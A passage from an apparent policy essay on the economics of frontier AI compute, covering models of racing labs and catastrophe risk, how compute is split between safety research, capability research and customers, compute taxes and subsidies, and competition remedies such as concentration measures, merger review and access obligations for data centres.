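|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the rules are, so after 69 months it has grown almost 2,900-fold. Even a research share of 0.06 per cent is then more than all the compute the lab owned at the start. The safe path therefore requires companies to keep building at today's pace for nearly six years while a rule keeps them from racing for the prize that motivates much of the building. Companies will not add this capacity unless customers pay for it.

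### Why breaking up dominance can speed up a race

Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab bears a smaller share of the danger, so it ignores more of the harm it does, and it has one more rival whose chance of the prize it can take. The hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. A competition authority that increased the number of frontier developers from three to four could therefore make all of them race harder.

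In Gan's calculation, each new lab adds a full set of its own compute, whereas a break-up would divide existing compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model that case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by holding the industry's total resources fixed. They find that more firms still means more speed, less safety and a higher risk. They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect to lose from the technology. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

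These findings suit the companies already ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics of a coordinated slowdown expect government intervention to protect incumbents and their profits. A regime can avoid part of the conflict by treating market power in AI development separately from market power in cloud computing. The models concern the number of companies racing to build the most capable AI. If more companies owned data centres and rented them out, this would weaken the large cloud providers without adding a company to that race, although cheaper capacity might help a new developer to enter.

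Restraint by a single company does not solve the problem either. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three labs. The White House Accord does not limit research shares, so in the model it does not slow the race.

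### How far to trust the result

There is little reason to trust the precise numbers. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. The 50 per cent research share for three labs is also an assumption, and Gan chose κ to reproduce it. Only the figures for other numbers of labs are results, and the one for four or five labs is hard to believe because those labs put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves none for customers.

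They can do this because the payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. Real developers have loans and leases to pay, and Anthropic would lose its revenue of $17 billion a quarter if it moved every chip to research. Including revenue would probably slow the race and narrow the gap between three labs and four. But it could have the opposite effect if better models brought in enough extra sales to pay for the research.

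The result also depends on how Gan counts danger. In the baseline, the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so a fourth lab reduces the danger from each of the others. Gan repeats the calculation with a fixed amount of danger per lab. The contest's contribution to the hurdle then peaks at three labs, and research shares can fall as more labs enter. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan tried, because there are more sources of danger.

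The case for a common rule is weaker when the risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the racing hurdle is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest for the prize explains 44 per cent of that gap, down from 65 per cent, when Gan averages over the order in which the causes are removed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes three labs choose a 50 per cent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future, which is reasonable, but the model offers little guidance to someone who accepts the survey figures.

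The labs in Gan's model also choose their speed once and never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies adjust continuously and find that both race when the danger is low, but can restrain themselves without any government when it is high, because each knows that the other will also stop. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their progress, since one that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the shared risk cancels out of each side's decision, and the fear of coming second dominates.

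*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from real people. It describes a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. As the title indicates, being behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. A lab game cannot show how a company's board would behave, but the result fits the idea that close competition is dangerous.

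Full publication of findings would reverse Gan's result. If every lab published its capability research immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each would bear the full danger of what it added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule however many there were. In practice, companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot keep published work from foreign rivals. The model also leaves out that publication removes the prize, which is one of the reasons investors pay for frontier training. A regime that required publication would reduce both dominance and the race, but it would probably also reduce private investment.

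### Whether customers or research should give up compute

Giving safety research more compute leaves less for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. It starts from the same scenario, in which capability research gets 50 per cent of compute, safety research 5 per cent and customer service 45 per cent. A regulator wants the largest reduction in danger for each unit of service that customers lose.

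Taking safety compute from customers reduces their service now but does not delay better models. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for chips, because the chips used for capability research become free only when the takeoff period ends. The more of those chips customers could use, the more they would lose from the delay. The safety compute should therefore come only from customers if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the takeoff, and partly from capability research if they can use less.

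Customers can never use more than 95 per cent in this model, because 5 per cent is reserved for safety. If the threshold is above 95 per cent, capability research should therefore contribute in every case.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Research speed responds less to compute (exponent 0.3, not 0.5) | 98.2% |
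| Research speed is proportional to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% |
| The value of extra service to customers diminishes faster (exponent 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9% |
| It diminishes more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

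Most of these changes alter how much harm comes from slowing research relative to taking compute from customers. For example, a lab with a large research budget loses less time when it gives up one percentage point of that budget. The length of the takeoff barely matters, because a longer takeoff increases the harm from both options.

Gan applies the rule to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Under the rule, the compute should come from capability research if research accounts for more than 64 per cent of spending, as it would if the whole 73 per cent were research. But that figure also includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent.

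If customers gave up services worth about two months of normal use, safety's share could rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 58 per cent. If they concentrated the same sacrifice early in the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early protects throughout the rest of the takeoff.

However, the companion paper covers a single lab that obeys its regulator, and competition would undo some of the gain. In the model of competing labs, Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 per cent and finds that the labs respond by racing harder, putting the other 75 per cent of their compute into capability research and leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on research. Requiring labs to devote more compute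 to safety therefore works much better when their capability research is also limited.

### When dearer or cheaper compute improves safety

Governments can also change the price of compute, for example by taxing or subsidizing it, and let companies decide how to use it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may make the system harder to keep safe.

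The effect of a higher compute price on safety depends on three numbers: α, the rate at which safety improves with the compute used for it; β, the rate at which performance improves with its own compute; and θ, how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Among identical developers, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1. If θ is 1.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 per cent. The extra compute adds more danger than the safety work can offset, so a higher price for compute helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19 per cent, so a higher price does harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved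 at similar rates as chatbots grew, but this is weak evidence about far more capable models.

A subsidy for one developer can also backfire. If the favoured company gains a modest advantage, its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the extra danger can outweigh whatever the favoured company does with its cheaper compute. This can happen even when the government subsidises the more careful company. That choice is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the two disagree greatly about how hard safety is and only the winner of their race can cause a disaster. When safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its competitor, but when they conflict very strongly, subsidising neither is safest.

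In the model, a very large subsidy does improve safety, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. But this creates a dominant company, which the regime was supposed to prevent. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A leader that profits from every further improvement would have less reason to slow down. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

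Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that more compute always speeds up development, but its effect on risk depends on how many companies are racing. More compute lowers risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number described above and raises it when there are more. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and capability. A general shortage of compute could therefore make a small group of developers less safe.

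### Three positions on investment

Some people want all investment in compute to keep growing. Their best argument is that nobody can identify the valuable projects in advance. USC Marshall's *Quoted* page on Shon Hiatt's comments to Bloomberg describes a simulated economy in which companies invest only on the basis of current returns. Investment looks more orderly, but productivity falls because companies skip a few apparently wasteful bets that would have transformed the economy. Supporters can add that much of the benefit of investment goes to customers, so companies may be investing too little even in the present boom. They can also cite Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), which, in Gan's summary, shows that faster progress can lower the total risk over time if stagnation is itself unsafe.

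This argument is strong for general-purpose capacity but weak for a race to the most capable model, where being first matters more than being useful. Comparisons with the railways also need care, because railway investors often lost their money but left behind track that lasted for generations, while most of the money spent on a data centre buys hardware that is obsolete within a few years.

Others want less investment altogether. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* argues that companies are building for unproven demand, and that their record debt and circular deals would spread the damage in a downturn. The Bank for International Settlements paper groups the boom with the canal and railway manias and the dotcom bubble. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) adds a safety argument. It finds that a small coordinated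 cut in AI capacity can improve human welfare, because each owner ignores how its own capacity affects the common risk, but it also constructs a case in which more capacity would be better.

The claim about demand looks too broad for 2026, when Anthropic was rationing paying customers' usage because it lacked servers. The concerns about debt are more convincing. But an across-the-board cut would remove capacity for customers, scientists and safety research as well as for racing, and the surviving companies might give up those other uses first.

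A third group would keep building but change what the chips are used for. Gan's results are the best argument for this position. In them, the danger comes mainly from how much compute goes into capability research, and the common rule moves chips from research to serving customers while the total keeps growing, so owners would still have something to sell. The position's weaknesses are that the regime must be able to monitor what companies use their compute for, and that some investors will leave once the largest returns are out of reach.

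Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5 per cent of GDP a year, over twice what the largest American technology companies were expected to spend on compute clusters in 2026. This is the most that people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, and it does not show that any particular limit on investment would do so.

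Uncertainty about the danger may justify moving gradually. Gans (2025) reports that in a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society should adopt a transformative technology slowly while it learns about the risks. But when people can learn only by using the technology, Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better. Both points support treating uses of computing power differently. Serving customers with existing models teaches people a lot, and they can usually correct mistakes. A frontier training run may create abilities nobody has seen before, and some mistakes may be impossible to correct.

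Redirecting compute therefore looks like the best starting point. But a general reduction would be safer if most uses of compute turned out to be dangerous, and there would be little reason to interfere if the risk of catastrophe were very low.

### A rule for sorting capacity by use

A regime should protect the return on a use of compute when that use benefits people who do not pay for it by more than the profit it takes from rivals plus the cost of the risk it adds. Nobody can measure these amounts exactly, but they differ enough between the main uses to allow a rough ranking.

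| Use | Unpaid benefits | Profit taken from rivals | Added shared risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate, from misuse and models already in use | Protect the ordinary return |
| Safety research | High | Low | Low, unless it also advances capability | Protect, and add public money |
| Scientific computing | High | Low | Usually low, but high in some areas of biology | Protect, and add public money with checks on dangerous work |
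| Frontier training | Potentially high | High | Highest | Protect only within a common limit |

Frontier training still has value under this rule. Better models may bring enormous benefits, and a company that trains within the common limit should be able to earn a return on them. The regime would stop protecting only the extra return from going faster than everyone else.

The rule can be applied to uses of computing power, but companies invest in chips, which can be switched between uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides between research, model development, customers and internal use. A company could build a data centre as protected inference capacity and later switch it to training, and it would have a strong incentive to do so. If the owner of the example data centre moved a tenth of its capacity from customers to research, it would lose about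 $1.8 billion of revenue in the first year. An increase of less than 0.2 percentage points in its chance of winning a lead worth $1 trillion would make up for the loss.

Even an on-site inspector would struggle to classify some computing work by purpose. Cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference, but not necessarily what it is for. Developers use AI models to help with AI research, so some inference is capability research. Safety work can also make models more capable. Gan tested fixed rules against 13 possible versions of how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, not knowing the right version added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk. When safety work did advance capability, the best fixed rule could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would.

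Companies do not yet keep the records that such a rule would need. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety rests on best-effort labels from a single week, and the company assesses its compute in total rather than by individual workload. A developer can also redirect money as easily as chips, so if a government subsidises its scientific computing, it can spend the savings on a training run. Charges have a similar problem, since *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* shows that a charge on AI capacity in one sector also changes investment in another.

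Protection should therefore depend on the use that an owner can prove, and a regime should treat capacity with no proven use as frontier training. Otherwise every company would call its data centres inference capacity. Existing hardware helps somewhat because it is not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic, for example, warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs. Chips that can link up only in small numbers would be much harder to switch to a large training run.

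Such restrictions make a data centre worth less to its owner, because it can serve only one kind of customer. If losing the option to sell to frontier developers lowered the rent by 10 per cent, that alone would stop the example data centre from being built.

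## How to find dominance and open access without removing the return

A rule that sorts computing power by use leaves open who owns the capacity and what they may charge for it. A company is dominant when it can set prices, terms or access for years without losing its position to rivals. High profits alone are weak evidence of dominance, because anyone who built data centres before the present shortage is earning them. If a regulator takes those profits away, fewer companies will build next time. The regulator therefore first has to find out which companies are dominant, looking separately at chip design, chip fabrication, cloud computing and AI models. Adding competitors is also riskier among frontier AI developers, where it may speed up the race between them, than among companies that rent out servers.

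### Why AI markets may concentrate

Korinek and Vipra start *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) from the costs of an AI model. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and then very little for each answer. If training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $50 a year, a developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $150 to recover its costs in a year, while one with 100 million has to charge only $60. This is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can enter another line of business cheaply.

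The fixed cost has been rising quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If customers' payments leave $12 billion a year to cover training, and staying at the frontier costs each company $3 billion, four companies can survive. If the cost then triples each year while the money available only doubles, there is room for two companies a year later and one the year after. If the market grows faster than the cost, the number can rise. Korinek and Vipra could not say in 2024 which would grow faster. Demand has been strong since then, as Anthropic's growth shows.

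Competition was fierce when they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led alone in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that beat the original version. In blind comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than twenty months, and many observers thought that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of producing answers. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Such prices are good for customers but leave nothing to pay for training, so companies without rich backers eventually drop out, and a fiercely competitive market can still become concentrated.

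Price competition has probably weakened since. A developer that is rationing its paying customers' usage, as Anthropic was in April, gains nothing by cutting its price to attract more customers. If so, new data centres would serve extra customers and also give developers a reason to undercut each other again.

Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market will "tip", as the markets for search engines and social networks did. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or two survivors could charge what they liked. Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI. Users are similarly reluctant to switch, but network effects are weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. AI also has a feedback loop that the older platforms lacked. A developer whose internal models are better at programming and research can build the next generation faster, and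 may pull further ahead each time. That lead could last if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out data centres and trains models. An integrated company can refuse to supply chips or capacity to rival developers, or supply them late or on worse terms. But integration may also lower the final price, because a separate chip designer, cloud provider and developer would each add their own profit margin. It also reduces hold-up. A cloud provider that builds a site for one developer risks that developer demanding lower rent once the building is finished, a risk it avoids if one company owns both the provider and the developer.

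### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Competition authorities often begin with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of all companies' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

For cloud computing, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives worldwide shares from Synergy Research Group. Amazon had 26 per cent in the third quarter, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 per cent each, SpaceX 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2 each. Another twelve companies had about 1 per cent. The index is therefore:

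26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) ≈ 1,360

The same calculation produces very different results at other layers. The fabrication shares come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Nvidia's share comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The model shares come from Korinek and Vipra and are three years old.

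| Layer | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | at least 5,320 |
| AI chip design, May 2026 | Nvidia about 70% | 4,900 to 5,800 |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,360 |
| Generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | at least 2,470, or 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft count as one |

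Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is about seven for cloud computing and less than two for fabrication. A regulator who looked only at the cloud would see an ordinary market with three strong leaders and miss that fabrication is close to a monopoly.

The last row shows how much the index depends on ownership. Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models, and treating the two companies as one seller nearly doubles the index. Similar ties exist throughout the industry, and the standard calculation ignores them unless the regulator decides to count two companies as one.

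Market shares also depend on how the market is defined. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Its share of all AI chips is lower because Google, Amazon and others design their own. The cloud figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI, and leave out capacity that companies keep for themselves. Meta is missing from Haranas's ranking, although Epoch AI lists it among the four largest owners of AI computing power, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic is listed as a cloud provider, although it rents most of the capacity it uses.

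Dominance has to last, so the trend in market share matters as much as its level. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that the combined share of the three largest cloud providers rose slowly from 61 to 63 per cent over the two years to late 2025. It has since fallen back to 61 per cent. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the past year, even though its cloud sales rose by 39 per cent. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, so the increase in competition may be temporary.

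The leader in AI models has already changed. OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69 per cent of the market at the end of 2023, when Anthropic was too small to list separately. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. Comparable current market shares would be hard to calculate because Google earns money from its models through search and office software as well as by selling access.

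Nvidia's share of chip design is also likely to shrink. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips will grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026, against 16.1 per cent for the graphics processors that Nvidia and its competitors sell. But TSMC makes the custom chips too, so competition in chip design does not reduce TSMC's dominance in fabrication, and may increase its bargaining power by giving it more customers who depend on it.

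### What a three-month lag in models can and cannot do

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best one was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run and keeps its lead for three months has to earn an extra $333 million a month from that lead to recover the cost. With a six-month lead, it would need half as much per month. A short lag is therefore strong evidence against lasting dominance in models, but it also gives investors reason to worry about the returns on frontier training.

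The lag varies by task and country. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, and Raschka found the best American open-weight model about six months behind. These comparisons cover released models, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead a developer's internal models are. Governments could also end this source of competition. Korinek and Vipra point out that open release would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe dangers.

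More importantly, a free model still needs chips, a data centre and electricity. Open weights move the customer's spending from the developer to whoever owns the hardware, where the index is highest. A rival to TSMC would need factories, machines from ASML and years of experience, none of which can be downloaded as model weights can. For now, the case for treating a company as dominant is strongest in fabrication and chip design, weaker in the cloud and weakest in models, where a regime should mainly watch for a lead that keeps growing.

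### Mergers, partnerships and exclusive deals

Merger review can apply at every layer, but the usual concentration index is a poor guide to which deals matter. The index rises by twice the product of the merging companies' market shares. If Amazon bought CoreWeave, the cloud index would rise by 104 points and remain well below the 1,800 threshold. If Microsoft bought the rest of OpenAI, it would rise by only about 38 points, because OpenAI has about 1 per cent of the cloud market. Yet that deal would join one of the largest owners of computing power to one of the leading developers. For deals between layers, an authority has to ask whether the merged company could cut off its rivals and whether it would gain by doing so.

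Companies can also get much of the benefit of a merger without merging. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. Korinek and Vipra suggest stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because know-how moves to the buyer long before a court can undo a deal.

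Authorities have investigated AI partnerships more often than they have changed them. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into the cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and published a staff report a year later. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not moved from influencing the company to controlling it. Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software makes better use of AI chips, in December 2024 after the US Justice Department investigated it. In 2022, however, Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm after the Federal Trade Commission challenged it. According to the AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, the commission feared that Nvidia would restrict rivals' access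 to Arm's technology.

Merger control does not reduce the rent a data centre earns, but it can remove a potential buyer. Suppose the owner of the example data centre sees a one-in-five chance of selling it after two years for 20 per cent more than its remaining earnings are worth. That prospect adds about $0.8 billion to the original net present value of $4.9 billion. If only the largest cloud providers would pay such a premium, a ban on selling to them would eliminate that gain. The loss matters most to smaller owners, whose entry the authority presumably wants to encourage.

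A ban on exclusive deals covers agreements between companies at different layers of the industry. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to stifle OpenAI, with which it had begun to compete. OpenAI also asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. The exclusive cloud arrangement ended because OpenAI needed more computing power than it could get from one supplier, and it now plans to rent capacity from a SoftBank subsidiary in Ohio. This suggests that high enough demand can end some exclusive deals without a regulator.

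A regulator should distinguish exclusivity from a commitment to buy a large volume. Lenders finance data centres because a tenant has promised years of rent, and making those promises unenforceable would raise the cost of capital for every site without a rich owner. Anthropic's promise to Amazon leaves it free to rent elsewhere, and equals only about 11 per cent of the commitments it disclosed in November. A ban should cover clauses that forbid a customer to use other suppliers, or a supplier to serve other customers. The ban will fail if companies replace those clauses with commitments so large that the customer has no money left for other suppliers.

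### Easier switching between clouds

Customers who cannot leave a cloud provider have to accept its prices. Moving is expensive because providers may charge for taking data out, and engineers have to rewrite software that depends on one provider's tools. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is a further obstacle in AI because many developers know it and it runs only on Nvidia's chips. The AI Now Institute proposes separating such software from the hardware or requiring it to work with other companies' chips. This is one of the few remedies that would apply to chip design.

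Europe has gone furthest on making it easier to switch cloud providers. The European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, bans switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which would bring extra duties. The usual test for gatekeepers requires a company to meet the criteria for three years, which Korinek and Vipra think may be too slow for AI. In Britain, a Competition and Markets Authority investigation concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended looking into special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

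A ban on switching charges removes only the income from locking in customers, so it should do little harm to a new data centre, which has not locked in any yet. A right to cancel long contracts could do much more. Suppose the example data centre's tenant has an even chance of leaving after two years, and a replacement would bring in 20 per cent less net cash. The net present value then falls from $4.9 billion to about $2.9 billion. Tenants would cancel mainly after rents had fallen, when the owner could least afford to lose them.

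Switching rules also achieve little in a shortage, because no other provider has spare capacity to offer a customer who wants to leave. The rules will become more useful as construction catches up with demand, and they impose little burden in the meantime, so there is a good case for adopting them early.

To make it easier for developers' customers to use competing models, Korinek and Vipra recommend common standards for connecting software to models, so that a business can change models without rewriting its products. They also favour services that offer several companies' models for one fee, because people who already pay a flat subscription rarely take out another. Neither measure affects what a data centre earns unless the developer renting it loses customers.

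### An access obligation on the example data centre

An access obligation requires an owner to let rivals or other users buy capacity on regulated terms. It can apply directly to cloud services, and a regulator could use the same principle to allocate scarce chips. The mildest form only forbids discrimination. Korinek and Vipra compare this with American public utility law, which requires a supplier to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. A stronger form sets aside part of the capacity and regulates its price.

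Suppose a regulator reserves 30 per cent of the example data centre for rivals, at a price that cuts the net cash from that part by 20 per cent. The whole site loses 6 per cent of its net cash, and its net present value falls from +$4.9 billion to +$2.2 billion, so the company still builds. If the regulated price cuts the net cash from the reserved part by half, the site loses 15 per cent and its net present value falls to −$1.9 billion. The table shows the net present value for other combinations, in billions of dollars.

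| Share of capacity reserved | Net cash on it cut by 20% | Net cash on it cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| 30% | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| 50% | +0.4 | −6.3 |

The project breaks even when the reserved share multiplied by the cut in net cash on that share equals about 10.9 per cent. With 30 per cent reserved, the regulator can therefore cut the net cash on that part by up to 36 per cent. Because running costs stay the same, a 20 per cent cut in net cash corresponds to a discount of only 16 to 18 per cent on the rental price.

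An obligation can be costly even without any discount. Suppose the regulated price matches the forecast, but net cash is equally likely to turn out 25 per cent higher or lower. If the market price rises, rivals take the reserved capacity at the old price. If it falls, they rent more cheaply elsewhere and the owner must find other customers at the lower price. The owner therefore bears the losses on the reserved capacity but gets none of the gains, which costs $1.7 billion on average when 30 per cent of the site is reserved. A regulator can avoid most of this cost by making rivals sign up for several years before construction, so that they share the risk.

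Non-discrimination rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain from competition. According to the AI Now Institute, Nvidia gave smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda preferential access to its best chips during the 2023 shortage, partly to weaken the large cloud providers that were designing their own. Nvidia used its dominance in chips to create competition in the cloud. A duty to treat every buyer alike would have made this harder, and the large providers could have used their bigger orders to crowd out the smaller companies.

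The regime must also decide who may use the reserved capacity. Frontier developers would be the most eager buyers, but cheaper compute for them could undermine a limit on capability research. Reserving it for smaller cloud companies, scientists and businesses that run existing models would reduce the owner's market power without speeding up frontier development.

### Evidence from telecoms

Telecoms regulators have imposed access obligations for decades, most often by requiring former monopolies to let competitors use their telephone lines. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years. Their statistical model allowed for regulators responding to investment as well as influencing it. They found that access regulation reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry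 as a whole. They also found that regulators tended to require more access after the established companies had invested more, and a company that expects this will invest less in the first place.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, reached a more favourable conclusion using detailed local data from Britain. Letting competitors install their own equipment in the former monopoly's exchanges increased the number of broadband connections only in the early years, but it continued to improve quality because the entrants offered faster services. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks and no duty to share them, increased both the number of connections and their quality. The two studies measure different things, and both can be right, because access can improve services on existing lines while reducing the incentive to lay new ones.

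Most of the copper telephone network was already in the ground when access rules arrived, and it kept working even if the owner stopped investing. Chips need replacing so soon that a bad access rule would quickly cause a shortage of capacity. However, investors in chips need to trust the regulator for only about five years at a time, rather than thirty. A regime could fix the access terms for the life of each generation of hardware and change them only for the next one.

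Telephone lines were also hard to duplicate, whereas a rival can build another data centre if it can get chips and power. The argument for open access is therefore strongest where the owner controls something others cannot build, such as the only large grid connection in a region. The argument is weak for servers once the shortage ends.

### Whether more competition means more innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages companies to innovate. The best-known compromise is an "inverted U", in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found this pattern among British listed companies between 1973 and 1994. It measured competition by how small profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

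Their explanation depends on the distance between rivals. When competition is strong, companies level with one another innovate more, because getting ahead is the only way to escape thin margins. A company far behind innovates less, because it would earn little even if it caught up. Later work has questioned how general the pattern is. Hashmi (2013), in *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers.

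If the explanation is right, the same policy would have opposite effects at different layers. Frontier developers are close together, so stronger competition would make them try harder, but that effort is also what makes racing dangerous. In fabrication, TSMC's rivals are far behind, and a rule that squeezed profits industry-wide might lead them to give up. A regulator that wants a second source of advanced chips should therefore let the challengers earn high margins. However, the evidence is about patents, so it may not apply to investment in data centres, which a company can build without inventing anything.

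### Regulating prices or returns

Some regulators go further and set what a company may earn. Rate-of-return regulation, the usual method for American electricity companies during much of the twentieth century, lets a company recover its running costs and the depreciation of its equipment, and earn a fair return on the equipment's remaining value. Regulators could in principle apply this to a dominant cloud provider. It would suit TSMC and Nvidia less well, because much of their value lies in knowledge and design, which their balance sheets do not fully record.

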